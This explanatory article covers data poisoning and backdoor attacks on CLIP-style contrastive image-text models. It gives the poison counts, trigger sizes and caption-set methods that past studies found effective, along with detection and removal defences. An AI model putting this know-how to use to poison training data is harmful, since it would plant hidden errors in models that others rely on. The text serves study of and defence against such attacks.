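# Why contrastive image-text objectives are unusually easy to poison

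## What is a contrastive image-text model, and what does poisoning one mean?

A contrastive image-text model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that learn to put a picture and its caption close together in a common space of numbers. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Its developers collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet, rather than paying people to sort pictures into fixed categories, and trained the two networks to match each image with its text (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). The finished model can sort pictures into almost any categories you can describe in words. Developers have since used it for image search, re-ranking search results and selecting the best image from a pool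 of candidates (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026, *Beyond Native Success*).

Poisoning a model means adding examples to its training data so that it learns a mistake the attacker chose. Carlini and Terzis (2021) were the first to try this on CLIP-style models, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. They used methods from earlier attacks on ordinary image classifiers but needed orders of magnitude fewer poisoned examples, because of how CLIP learns.

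### Two encoders and one space

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the input's embedding. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford and colleagues tried two standard designs for the image encoder, the ResNet and the Vision Transformer. The text encoder is a Transformer like the ones inside language models. Both encoders produce lists of the same length, so a program can compare any image with any text. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The program rescales the lists so that both arrows have length one, multiplies the lists entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

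Real scores occupy a narrow part of that range. To build a public collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, scored candidates with one of OpenAI's CLIP models and dropped every English pair below 0.28. With a slightly lower threshold for other languages, this step removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates. A score of 0.3 is therefore a good match by CLIP's standards, and a gap of a few hundredths between two captions can determine which one the model ranks higher.

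### The batch, the loss and the temperature

Radford and colleagues first trained their networks to predict each caption word by word. Learning was slow because many different texts can accompany the same picture. They then switched to the easier task of matching each image with its whole text, which made learning about four times as efficient as predicting the caption's words as an unordered set.

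In the easier task, the model chooses among the pairs in a batch. CLIP trains on batches of 32,768 pairs. Each image has its own caption, and the other 32,767 captions in the batch serve as mismatches, or in-batch negatives. Nobody picks these negatives or checks that they are wrong. Two photos of dogs may well land in the same batch, and then each photo's caption counts as a mismatch for the other photo.

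Training adjusts both encoders so as to reduce a single number, the loss. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, write it out as follows:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\left(\langle z_j^I, z_j^T\rangle/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\left(\langle z_j^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau\right)} \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\left(\langle z_k^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\left(\langle z_j^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau\right)}
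$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs in the batch, $z_j^I$ is the embedding of the $j$-th image, and $z_j^T$ is the embedding of its caption. Both embeddings have length one, so their dot product, written with angle brackets, is their cosine similarity. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that divides every similarity. Applying $\exp$ makes every score positive and stretches the gaps between them.

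In the first half of the formula, the top of the fraction is the score of image $j$ with its own caption, and the bottom is the sum of its scores with every caption in the batch, including its own. The fraction lies between 0 and 1, and we can read it as the probability the model assigns to the right caption. The negative logarithm of that probability is close to zero when the probability is near 1, and it grows without limit as the probability shrinks. The second half does the same for each caption $k$, comparing it with all the images in the batch. People call the loss symmetric because the two halves have equal weight.

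A made-up batch of three shows what the temperature does. Suppose a photo of a dog scores 0.30 with its own caption, 0.25 with a caption about a wolf and 0.05 with a caption about a teapot. The probabilities then come out, after rounding, like this:

| Temperature | Own caption | Wolf caption | Teapot caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 35% | 29% |
| 0.07 | 66% | 32% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 0.7% | practically 0 |

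A lower temperature magnifies small gaps. It also concentrates the competition on the wrong captions that most resemble the right one, so that at 0.07 the teapot hardly matters and the wolf still does. CLIP learns its temperature along with everything else. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and did not let it fall below 0.01. (Some papers, among them that of Xiang and colleagues, multiply by a scaling factor where this formula divides by $\tau$; the factor is simply $1/\tau$.)

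The contrastive loss has no list of categories, and no term in it depends on whether a caption is true. Any image and caption that arrive as a pair count as a match. Radford and colleagues suggest thinking of each training step as a new, small classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example of each, where the captions define the classes. On that view, anyone who writes a caption for the training data is also defining a class.

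### Two ways to use the finished model

Zero-shot classification needs no further training. The user writes a short text prompt for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding, the image encoder does the same for the picture, and the model picks the class whose prompt embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes of object, the best CLIP model got 76.2% right without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. Radford and colleagues had to combine many differently worded prompts for each class to reach that accuracy.

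A linear probe uses only the image encoder. The user freezes the encoder, runs labelled pictures through it, and trains a simple classifier that predicts each label from a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. A planted error can therefore show up in a linear probe only if it has reached the image embeddings. Carlini and Terzis, for instance, trained their probes on 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures and checked whether the poisoned photo was still misclassified.

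### Planting an error

The attacker in this literature can only add image-text pairs to the training set, and cannot change the training code or the loss, or control how others later use the model. Yang and colleagues assume the attacker knows the architecture, the training algorithm and its settings, but they cap the added examples at 1% of the dataset. Someone who can directly change the weights of a trained encoder is a different and much stronger attacker.

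That one power is realistic because of where the captions come from. Schuhmann and colleagues started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and looked for images with alt-text, the description a page's author supplies for people and programs that cannot see the picture. Software then removed very short texts, tiny files and low-scoring pairs. Nobody reviewed the pairs one by one, which would have been impossible with billions of them, so anyone who puts a picture and a description online is a potential contributor. The published dataset also lists the pictures' web addresses instead of including the pictures, and the picture at an address can change after the compilers have seen it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that an outsider could have taken control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, an earlier set of about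 400 million pairs, for $60. They looked for signs that somebody had already done so and found none. People labelled ImageNet's pictures by hand, so a dog filed under "basketball" would have to get past a person who was looking at it. Hand labelling is not complete protection, however, because Carlini and colleagues found the same weakness in three older sets of labelled faces, which also circulate as lists of addresses.

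Targeted poisoning aims to change how a model classifies a single image. Suppose an attacker wants a model to label one particular photo of a dog as a basketball. The attacker adds that photo to the training data several times, each time with a different caption that mentions basketball. Basketball is the target concept, and the captions together make up the caption set. If the attack works, the model will label this photo a basketball and still recognise other dogs as dogs. Carlini and Terzis found no statistically significant drop in zero-shot accuracy in any of the models they poisoned, so the usual tests would not have revealed the attack. The US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) distinguishes targeted poisoning from availability poisoning, which degrades a model across the board and which standard performance metrics usually reveal.

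A backdoor makes a model misclassify any image that contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, the attacker pastes the same small pattern onto many different photos and gives them all captions about basketball. Since the photos have little else in common, the model learns to associate the trigger with those captions. It then classifies a photo of a dog as a basketball if the trigger is present and as a dog if it isn't. Carlini and Terzis used a 16×16-pixel checkerboard on 224×224-pixel images, which covers about 0.5% of the picture.

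These attacks target the image encoder, and there is direct evidence that they can compromise it. Xiang and colleagues reproduced the Carlini–Terzis backdoor on OpenAI's released CLIP weights, then swapped encoders between the clean and poisoned models. On a ten-class test, the poisoned image encoder paired with a clean text encoder gave the attacker's answer 99.99% of the time. The clean image encoder paired with the poisoned text encoder gave it 9.9% of the time, the same as two clean encoders. In this experiment, at least, the text encoder contained almost none of the backdoor.

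The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison rate is their share of the training set, so 300 bad pairs in a set of three million give a count of 300 and a rate of 0.01%. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, but experiments differ in what they count as an attempt. For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and counted the share that mislabelled the chosen image, while Xiang and colleagues tested one model on many cases. A 50% rate therefore means that half of the trained models failed in the first experiment, and that a single model failed on half of the test cases in the second. The rate also depends on the task. The backdoor that was almost perfect at classification in Xiang and colleagues' reproduction scored 0.0001 when they used the same model to match images with texts in a search.

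A dirty-label attack uses examples whose labels are plainly wrong, like a dog captioned as a basketball. In a clean-label attack, the labels look correct to a reviewer, and the attacker makes small changes to the images instead. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) showed that one such image can be enough when a developer adapts an already trained network to a new task, while an attack on a network trained from scratch took about 50. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones. An attack on CLIP with false captions will therefore seem to need few poisoned examples compared with a clean-label attack on an ordinary classifier, even if the two models are equally vulnerable. The distinction is also less clear for web data. NIST defines a clean-label attacker as one who controls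 the examples but not their labels. Someone who replaces the picture behind a web address fits that definition because the caption stays the same, but the caption no longer matches the image.

Carlini and Terzis added three false image-caption pairs to a training set of three million, and the model then gave the chosen image the chosen label, one of 1,000 possible, about 40% of the time. It is surprising that so few were enough. Captions may be part of the reason, since thousands of different sentences can attach an image to the same concept and none has to describe it accurately. The loss may also contribute, because it scores a poisoned pair only relative to the other pairs in its batch. The test may matter too, because prompts such as "a photo of a basketball" resemble the captions the attacker planted. Each of these explanations would place the cause in the contrastive objective or in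 the data and tests usually used with it. Carlini and Terzis point to overfitting, which they take to be worse in contrastive models than in supervised ones, but large networks of every kind memorise odd examples. If memorisation is the main cause, a model that learns from fixed labels or by predicting the next word should be about as easy to poison, once the attacker has the same freedom to add false examples.

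## How few poisoned pairs are enough, and why do millions of clean pairs not drown them out?

Three poisoned pairs can be enough to mislead a model about one photo, and somewhere between 75 and a few hundred can be enough to plant a backdoor. These figures come from models trained on about three million pairs, so the poison made up between one part in a million and one part in ten thousand of the data. The clean pairs mostly don't counteract the poison, mainly because hardly any of them are related to the poisoned photo or the trigger.

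### The smallest numbers that worked

Carlini and Terzis trained models on two sets of captioned pictures from the internet, the three million pairs of Conceptual Captions (CC3M) and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, a collection of Flickr photos. They used an open-source version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder and trained for 30 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 1,024 pairs, 1/32 of OpenAI's batch size. Each model took roughly 100 GPU-hours on CC3M and 600 on YFCC, so such experiments are expensive to repeat.

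For each targeted attack, they took a random photo from the part of Conceptual Captions (CC3M) that they did not train on and chose a random ImageNet class as the wrong answer. They then added between 1 and 512 copies of the photo to the training data, with captions about that class. On CC3M, three copies worked 40% of the time, while a random guess among the 1,000 classes would pick the target class 0.1% of the time. On YFCC, 15 copies among 15 million pairs worked 20% of the time.

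Carlini and Terzis conclude that the larger dataset isn't much harder to poison, which is slightly generous. The poison rate was one in a million in both cases, but the attack worked half as often with 15 copies on YFCC as with three on the smaller dataset. Neither the count nor the rate alone explains this, since more copies should have helped and equal rates should have given about the same result. The two datasets also differ in their captions, so size may not be the cause.

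Backdoors take more poisoned pairs than targeted errors do. With 300 poisoned pairs in CC3M, all carrying the checkerboard in the upper-left corner, Carlini and Terzis reached a 50% attack success rate in zero-shot classification. They could plant many targeted errors in one model but only one backdoor, so they had to train 32 models for each poison count, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours in total.

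Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, planted the same kind of backdoor much more easily. They also trained a ResNet-50 CLIP model on CC3M, with "banana" as the target class. When they added the trigger to ImageNet test images from other classes, the model trained with 75 poisoned pairs labeled 95.26% of them as bananas. The share was 98.1% with 300 poisoned pairs and 99.94% with 1,500. They trained one model for each count, so the figures don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

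At 300 poisoned pairs, then, one study found 50% and the other 98%. A third result helps narrow down the reasons for the difference. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the Carlini–Terzis attack on CC3M, which had shrunk to 2.3 million pairs because many of its web addresses no longer worked. They poisoned 0.01% of those pairs, or about 230, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time.

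| | Carlini and Terzis | Bansal and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs | 300 | 300 | about 230 |
| Training pairs | 3 million | 3 million | 2.3 million |
| Epochs | 30 | 64 | 30 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 128 | 1,024 |
| Optimiser | momentum SGD | AdamW | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Poisoned captions | taken from the training data | template, like the test prompts | template, like the test prompts |
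| Trigger | checkerboard in a fixed corner | noise patch in a random place | checkerboard |
| Attack success rate | about 50% | 98.1% | 100% |

A near-perfect backdoor doesn't require the extra training that Bansal and colleagues used. With more epochs and smaller batches, they made about 17 times as many weight updates as Carlini and Terzis did. But Huang and colleagues kept the original batch size and number of epochs and still got 100% attack success.

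Patch position doesn't explain the gap either. In a separate test, Carlini and Terzis found that 75 poisoned pairs had almost no effect when the patch was placed randomly, but a clear effect when it was always in the same corner. Random placement worked better only above 300 pairs. Bansal and colleagues used random placement and got 95% with 75 pairs, although the earlier test suggests that this should have had almost no effect.

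The remaining possible causes are the optimiser (the rule that turns the loss into weight changes), the learning rate, the caption wording and the choice of target class. Template captions such as "a photo of a banana" are a plausible cause because they are nearly identical to the test prompts. AdamW, which scales the update separately for each weight, may also fit rare examples faster than momentum SGD. None of the three studies varied these factors one at a time, so the difference at 300 remains unexplained.

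The number also depends on the trigger and the image encoder. Huang and colleagues did a rough search for the lowest poison rate that gave each trigger a high success rate, using the same loss throughout. With a ResNet-50, the patch needed 0.01%. Five other triggers, including a colour filter, a slight warping of the picture and a faint overlay, needed 0.1%, and at that rate they succeeded between 67% and 98% of the time. With a Vision Transformer, even the patch needed 0.1%. The figure of 300 pairs therefore applies to a conspicuous patch and a ResNet-50, and an attacker with a subtler trigger or a different network may need ten times as many.

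### Why the clean pairs don't correct the error

Every pair in a batch changes the weights of both encoders a little. A teapot photo with a caption about a teapot brings teapot images and teapot captions closer together, but it has very little effect on where the model places a photo with a checkerboard in its corner. To cancel the backdoor directly, clean pairs would have to contain the checkerboard together with ordinary captions, and in an ordinary dataset none of them do. The checkerboard appears only with captions about the target concept, so no training pair directly teaches the model to unlearn the association.

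The same is true of a targeted photo, provided it isn't already in the dataset with its true caption. Carlini and Terzis chose photos from outside the training set, so the model saw them only in the poisoned pairs. An attacker who picked a popular photo that thousands of web pages describe correctly would have to overcome those correct captions, and the three-pair result doesn't cover that case.

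Clean pairs do counteract the poison indirectly. A network tends to treat similar images alike, so thousands of other dog photos with captions about dogs draw the chosen dog photo towards dog captions. To fit the poisoned pairs, the model has to treat this photo as an exception to what it has learned about dogs, which it can do because the photo differs from every other dog photo in many small details. A trigger makes this easier because the same small feature marks every exception. In a test with 75 poisoned pairs, Carlini and Terzis found that a 2×2-pixel patch was too small to work, but a 4×4 patch, 16 pixels out of about 50,000, was enough.

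The loss also gives more influence to pairs that the model fits badly. In the image-to-caption half of the loss, a pair adds $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the image's own caption. If $s$ is the similarity of the two and $\tau$ is the temperature, the slope of that term is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial s} = -\frac{1-p}{\tau}$$

This slope is how strongly the pair pulls its image and caption together. Suppose the model gives the right caption of a clean pair a probability of 90%, and the caption of a poisoned pair 1%. Then $1-p$ is 0.1 for the clean pair and 0.99 for the poisoned one, so the poisoned pair pulls about ten times as hard. As the model gets better at the clean pairs, they pull less, while the poisoned pair keeps pulling hard until the model fits it too.

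Repetition also helps the attacker. Over 30 epochs, the model sees three poisoned pairs a total of 90 times, and 300 pairs 9,000 times, so it can learn them well before training ends. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which studies attacks through caption text, reports that single-image poisoning on CC3M passed 50% success by the second epoch. Success levelled off at 35 captions per image.

If clean pairs fail to cancel a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger, then training on more of them afterwards shouldn't help much either. Bansal and colleagues tested this by taking a model with 1,500 poisoned pairs in its training data and training it for ten more epochs on 100,000 clean pairs with the same contrastive loss. The attack success rate for a patch trigger fell only from 99.94% to 99.8%. Across three other triggers, the largest fall was from 83.58% to 70.12%. They used a learning rate 50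 times lower than in the original training, so a higher rate might have removed more of the backdoor. But at the same low rate, adding a second training objective cut the patch trigger's success rate to 10.46%.

Earlier training on clean pairs gives little protection either. Bansal and colleagues took OpenAI's released CLIP model, which had been trained on 400 million pairs, and trained it further on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned. The backdoor then worked 94.6% of the time, while ordinary zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%. This is an easier attack than poisoning the original 400 million pairs, because the poison made up 0.3% of the new data. Still, it shows that a model trained on hundreds of millions of ordinary pictures can quickly learn a rule that none of them contradicts.

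The rule can be strong enough to override everything else in the picture. Bansal and colleagues added a trigger, a faint layer of noise over the whole image, to photos and measured how far their embeddings moved. In a clean model, the distances correspond to a cosine similarity of 0.8 between a photo and its altered copy. In the poisoned model, the similarity was only 0.19, and the altered photos formed their own cluster regardless of what they originally showed.

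### Does the count matter, or the share?

If the argument so far is right, an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned pairs, however many clean ones there are. Carlini and Terzis tested this by keeping the poison fixed and changing the size of the dataset. Training 32 models for every setting would have taken too much compute, so they trained eight and replaced the success rate with a measure they called the backdoor z-score. This is the average similarity between triggered images minus the average similarity between ordinary images, divided by the standard deviation for ordinary images. In their model, two random ordinary images had a similarity of about 0.1. After they poisoned 0.01% of the data, two random images with the trigger had a similarity of 0.78, about five standard deviations higher.

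With 300 poisoned pairs, the score stayed almost constant as the dataset grew from 50,000 pairs to three million, even though the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, the score stayed high up to a million pairs, then dropped at two million and three million. Carlini and Terzis suggest that above some threshold number of poisoned pairs, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack.

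The drop at 75 poisoned pairs makes it hard to be confident about much larger datasets. If 75 pairs are enough for a million clean ones but not for two million, the threshold rises with the size of the dataset, and the flat line for 300 pairs may start to fall beyond three million. Bansal and colleagues also saw no decline when they put 1,500 poisoned pairs into datasets of 500,000, 1.5 million and 3 million (attack success was 99.73%, 98.85% and 99.94%). But 1,500 is so far above the minimum that a modest rise in the threshold would not show. They also got 95% success from 75 pairs in three million, where Carlini and Terzis saw the attack weaken, so the threshold must depend on how the model is trained as well as on the amount of data.

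Nobody in these studies trained a model from scratch on hundreds of millions of pairs. Researchers have reported roughly constant poison counts for language models too, but those models learn from a different objective. For a dataset of 400 million pairs, the results above are compatible with an attacker needing anywhere from a few hundred poisoned pairs to tens of thousands (0.01% would be 40,000). Even the larger number is a small fraction of the dataset, and an attacker could realistically supply it.

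The z-score also has a limitation, because it shows that a backdoor has pulled triggered images close together but not that they are close to the target caption, which is what the attacker cares about. It is still a reasonable stand-in. Carlini and Terzis found that the more similar two images are, the more likely the model is to put them in the same class, and that this likelihood rises steeply.

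### Room for exceptions

If the model fits the poison by making exceptions, then a larger network, which has room for more exceptions, should be easier to poison. Carlini and Terzis found this when they shrank the model. Networks with one million parameters (adjustable weights) never learned the backdoor. With five million parameters, the results varied, with a z-score of 5.4 in some runs and 0.3 in others. At 30 million parameters, it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. They didn't test anything larger because of the cost. The larger models were also more accurate, so making models better may not make them safer.

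Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of exception-making directly in *Captured by Captions*, though they weren't studying attacks. Their measure, CLIPMem, compares a model trained on a particular pair with one trained on the same data without that pair. Each model gets an alignment score for the pair, which is the similarity between the image and its caption, minus both the image's average similarity to unrelated captions and the caption's average similarity to unrelated images. The score is high when the model matches the image and caption closely to each other but not to unrelated ones. CLIPMem is the difference between the two models' scores, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

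Subtracting the second model's score separates memorisation from ordinary learning. A clear photo of a fire hydrant captioned "a fire hydrant" will score well in both models, because the second model can learn the match from other hydrants, so the pair's CLIPMem is low. A pair whose caption no other data would predict will score well only in the model that trained on it, so its CLIPMem is high. Training two new models for every pair would take far too much compute, so Wang and colleagues gave one model 5,000 pairs that the other never saw and scored them all with the same two models.

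They then shuffled the captions of 500 of those 5,000 pairs, so that each of the 500 images had a caption belonging to another. The mis-captioned pairs had an average CLIPMem of 0.586, while the remaining clean pairs had 0.440. In a model trained without shuffled captions, the clean pairs had 0.438. The wrong pairs therefore hardly disturbed what the model learned about the right ones, which fits the finding that poisoned models do as well as clean ones on standard tests. The clean pairs' scores are also well above zero, so CLIP memorises ordinary pairs to a fair degree and wrong ones more. Poisoning thus exploits memorisation that also happens in ordinary training.

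Wang and colleagues ran these experiments on only about 70,000 pairs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with human-written captions. They trained in batches of 128 for 100 epochs, which gives a model plenty of opportunity to memorise each pair. They also replaced about 0.7% of the training captions, a much higher rate than in the poisoning attacks. To check that repetition wasn't responsible, they trained another pair of models on about seven million YFCC pairs for a single epoch. The average CLIPMem was 0.425, barely lower than on COCO, and the most memorised pairs again had vague or wrong captions, such as "Day Four set here." They did not shuffle any captions in that run, so it supports the general pattern but doesn't reproduce the comparison between 0.586 and 0.440.

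Wang and colleagues also report that the text encoder memorises more than the image encoder. They scored each encoder separately with an older measure of how consistently an encoder treats altered versions of the same input. The text encoder averaged 0.209 and the image encoder 0.168. I would not draw strong conclusions from this gap.

The same paper later reports a score of 0.209 for the image encoder. The two tests altered their inputs differently, one by cropping the pictures and the other by swapping between five human-written captions.

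The result also seems to clash with the encoder-swapping experiment of Xiang and colleagues, in which the poisoned image encoder carried nearly all of the backdoor, but the two experiments used different kinds of mismatched pairs. When Wang and colleagues shuffled captions, each wrong caption went with one image, so training could reduce the loss by moving the caption's embedding, the image's or both. An attacker pairs one photo or trigger with many different captions, and Carlini and Terzis argue that moving the one image is then simpler than moving all of the captions.

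### Poisoned images are easy to spot

If no clean pair affects a rule, the images that follow it should have no clean neighbours in the embedding space. Huang and colleagues found this in their poisoned models, where images with the trigger formed a tight group far from the clean images. They then drew random batches and measured the distance from each image to its 16th-nearest neighbour in the batch. This distance is usually short for a clean image, since a batch tends to contain other pictures and captions on similar subjects, but it is long for a poisoned image.

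Poisoned images are isolated partly because the poison rate is low. If one pair in 10,000 is poisoned and a batch of 1,024 contains one such pair, there is about a 90% chance that the other 1,023 are all clean. The poisoned image's nearest neighbours are then clean images that are far from it. When Huang and colleagues increased the amount of poison in a batch, the distances from poisoned images to their nearest neighbours shrank sharply, because some of those neighbours were now poisoned too. An attacker who uses very few pairs therefore leaves each poisoned image more isolated.

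This makes poisoned pairs easy to find with standard outlier-detection methods, some of them decades old. Huang and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it rates a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. For the patch trigger at a 0.01% poison rate, the simple distance measure scored 99.75%, and two refinements that also consider how crowded an image's neighbours are scored 99.86%. An existing method for classifiers with fixed labels, which looks for unusually low loss early in training, scored 27.86%. Huang and colleagues think the loss is a noisy signal in contrastive training because it depends on which other pairs are in the batch.

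Even a detector with an excellent score raises many false alarms when poison is this rare. When set to catch 95% of the poisoned pairs, the best detector also flags 0.25% of the clean ones. In a dataset of 2.3 million pairs, that is more than 5,000 clean pairs alongside about 220 poisoned ones. These false alarms do little harm, since Huang and colleagues removed the backdoor by discarding the most suspicious 10% of the data and retraining, and accuracy fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. The detector needs embeddings from a model already trained on the poisoned data. It also did much worse with a Vision Transformer when the poisoned captions were truthful, scoring about 70%, although that attack worked only 19% of the time.

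When Huang and colleagues ran their detector on CC3M without adding any poison, it flagged two kinds of odd picture. Some were placeholders for images that were no longer available, still paired with the original captions. The others were near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, which appeared 798 times with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon." These cake pairs make up about 0.03% of the dataset, and there are more than twice as many of them as Carlini and Terzis used for their backdoor.

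Huang and colleagues suspected that the cake had become a trigger by accident. To test this, they started from one of the cake pictures and searched for a small pattern that would move any picture's embedding towards the cake caption when pasted on. The pattern they found worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test images in their own CC3M model. They ran the same search on a public ResNet-50 model that the developers of OpenCLIP, the open-source CLIP project, had trained on CC12M, a related set of 12 million pairs. The pattern found there worked 98.92% of the time.

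A search like this can sometimes find a pattern that fools a model even if the training data contained no trigger. As a control, Huang and colleagues ran it twice with "a photo of great white shark" as the target, and the resulting patterns worked 45.37% and 13.09% of the time. The cake result is clearly different, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because they started the shark searches from random pixels and the cake search from a real cake. The cake caption is also true, unlike an attacker's captions, so the model's only mistake is giving the cake too much weight when the rest of the picture shows something else. An accidental backdoor is the most likely explanation, and a search that started from a shark photo would test it better.

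## Why is a caption that only mentions the target concept enough?

A caption that only mentions the target concept is enough because the caption itself serves as the label. An ordinary image classifier trains on images paired with class numbers from a fixed list, so an attacker who wants a dog classified as "basketball" has to get the basketball number attached to its image. CLIP's loss instead pulls the image towards the embedding of its whole caption, with no fixed list of classes. Training on clean captions places almost any sentence containing "basketball" in the region of the embedding space associated with that word, so the attacker needs no particular wording.

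The model learns the clean pairs before the poisoned ones. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman explain that clean pairs on one subject resemble each other, so their weight updates point in much the same direction and add up quickly. A poisoned pair resembles nothing else in the data, so the model brings its image and caption together more slowly early in training. By the time the model fits the poisoned photo to its caption, thousands of ordinary pairs have placed "basketball" near pictures of basketball.

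CLIP's weak grasp of grammar further loosens what counts as a label for the target concept. According to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models like CLIP typically give "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass" nearly indistinguishable embeddings. They rely on the content words and mostly ignore how the sentence connects them. One reason is that captions rarely describe what is absent. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of training captions contain a negation. A caption saying there is no basketball in the picture should therefore poison a model about as well as one saying there is, although the poisoning experiments discussed here didn't test this.

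### Where the captions come from

Carlini and Terzis built their caption sets in two ways. The first, which they call naive, reuses every caption in the training data that contains the target word, so the attacker doesn't need to know how anyone will use the model. The second copies the 80 prompts that OpenAI wrote for zero-shot classification, such as "a photo of a basketball" and "a toy basketball", so the attacker has to know those prompts. Their backdoors used only captions from the training data, so the 50% success rate at 300 pairs didn't depend on copying the test prompts.

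Both methods are still standard. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) describes the same two, and *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) uses any caption containing the word "banana" as the target.

An attacker can even leave the captions alone. Bansal and colleagues pasted the trigger onto 1,500 training images whose true captions already mentioned bananas. The backdoor then worked 83.58% of the time, against 99.94% when they put a similar trigger on random images and replaced the captions with template sentences about bananas. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from the wording, because most of the images in the first version presumably showed real bananas, so the model could match them to their captions using the fruit and rely less on the trigger.

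Searching for captions that contain a word also returns some poor ones. Carlini and Terzis give the example "basketball hoop with no net on side of rural home", which describes part of a house. They say the attack still works because most of the captions are good. A small calculation shows why a majority is enough.

Suppose the attacker pairs one photo of a dog with these five captions (the first and last come from Carlini and Terzis, and the rest are made up):

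| Caption | Similarity to "basketball" |
|---|---|
| basketball point guard attempts a dunk against sports team | 0.8 |
| boy asleep on the bus with a basketball in his lap | 0.8 |
| signed basketball for sale, slightly worn | 0.8 |
| muddy basketball in the long grass behind the school | 0.8 |
| basketball hoop with no net on side of rural home | 0.3 |

The similarities are invented too. Let $b$ be the direction in the embedding space that stands for basketball, and write each caption's embedding as

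$$t_i = a_i\,b + \sqrt{1-a_i^2}\;u_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the similarity in the table, and $u_i$ is everything else in the caption (the bus, the grass, the house), which we assume is unrelated to $b$ and to the other captions. If the captions stay fixed, the photo is closest to all five on average when it points in the direction of their sum. The basketball parts add up to 3.5. The leftover parts point in different directions, so they add up to only about 1.5. The photo then has a similarity of 0.92 to basketball, higher than that of any single caption in the table. If the hoop caption had been as similar to basketball as the others, this would have been 0.95.

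So the hoop caption does little harm in a set of five, because no other caption mentions the rural house. It matters more in a smaller set. The similarity falls from 0.92 to 0.83 with only two good captions and the hoop, and to 0.3 with the hoop alone. The calculation also assumes that the leftovers are unrelated. If most of the captions mentioned a crowd as well as a basketball, the crowd parts would add up too, and the photo would move towards pictures of crowds.

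### The model can move the image or the caption

The calculation above kept the caption embeddings fixed, but the loss also lets them move. Carlini and Terzis see this as the one way in which contrastive models are harder to poison than ordinary classifiers. A classifier's labels are fixed, so it can fit a mislabelled image only by changing how it processes the image. CLIP trains both encoders, so it can fit a bad pair by moving the image's embedding toward the caption's, the caption's toward the image's, or both.

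(Carlini and Terzis write that the model can "minimize" the inner product of the two embeddings in these ways. The sense requires "maximize", because training raises the similarity of a matched pair, as they say themselves earlier in the paper.)

This attacker succeeds only if training moves the image's embedding. Suppose the model fits the dog photo and the bus caption by moving the caption's embedding toward those of dog photos. The loss for that pair falls, but the embeddings of the photo and the prompt "a photo of a bus" haven't moved, so at test time the model still classifies the photo as a dog. An attacker who only needed either encoder to be wrong wouldn't have this problem, and Carlini and Terzis report that they could also poison the text encoder.

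The solution is to use varied captions, so that moving the one image is simpler than moving every caption. Suppose, in the example with five captions, that training only raises the sum of the five similarities, ignoring the mismatched pairs in the batch. Each caption appears in one pair, so it gets one pull of strength 1. The photo appears in all five pairs, and its five pulls point in roughly the same direction and combine to a strength of 3.8. The photo therefore moves further in each step than any of the captions does.

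The attacker would lose this advantage by using the same caption five times. The photo and the caption would each get a combined pull of 5, so they could meet in the middle.

The text encoder could instead fit the pairs more easily by moving the word "basketball" itself, which would move all five captions at once. Training on the clean data works against this, because moving the word would pull thousands of correct captions away from their own pictures and raise the loss on all of them. No clean pair constrains the dog photo's embedding so directly. The same reasoning applies to a backdoor, where each pair has a different image and a different caption. The images share a trigger that appears nowhere else in the data, while the captions share a word that appears in many clean pairs, so changing how the model encodes the trigger raises the loss less than changing how it encodes the word.

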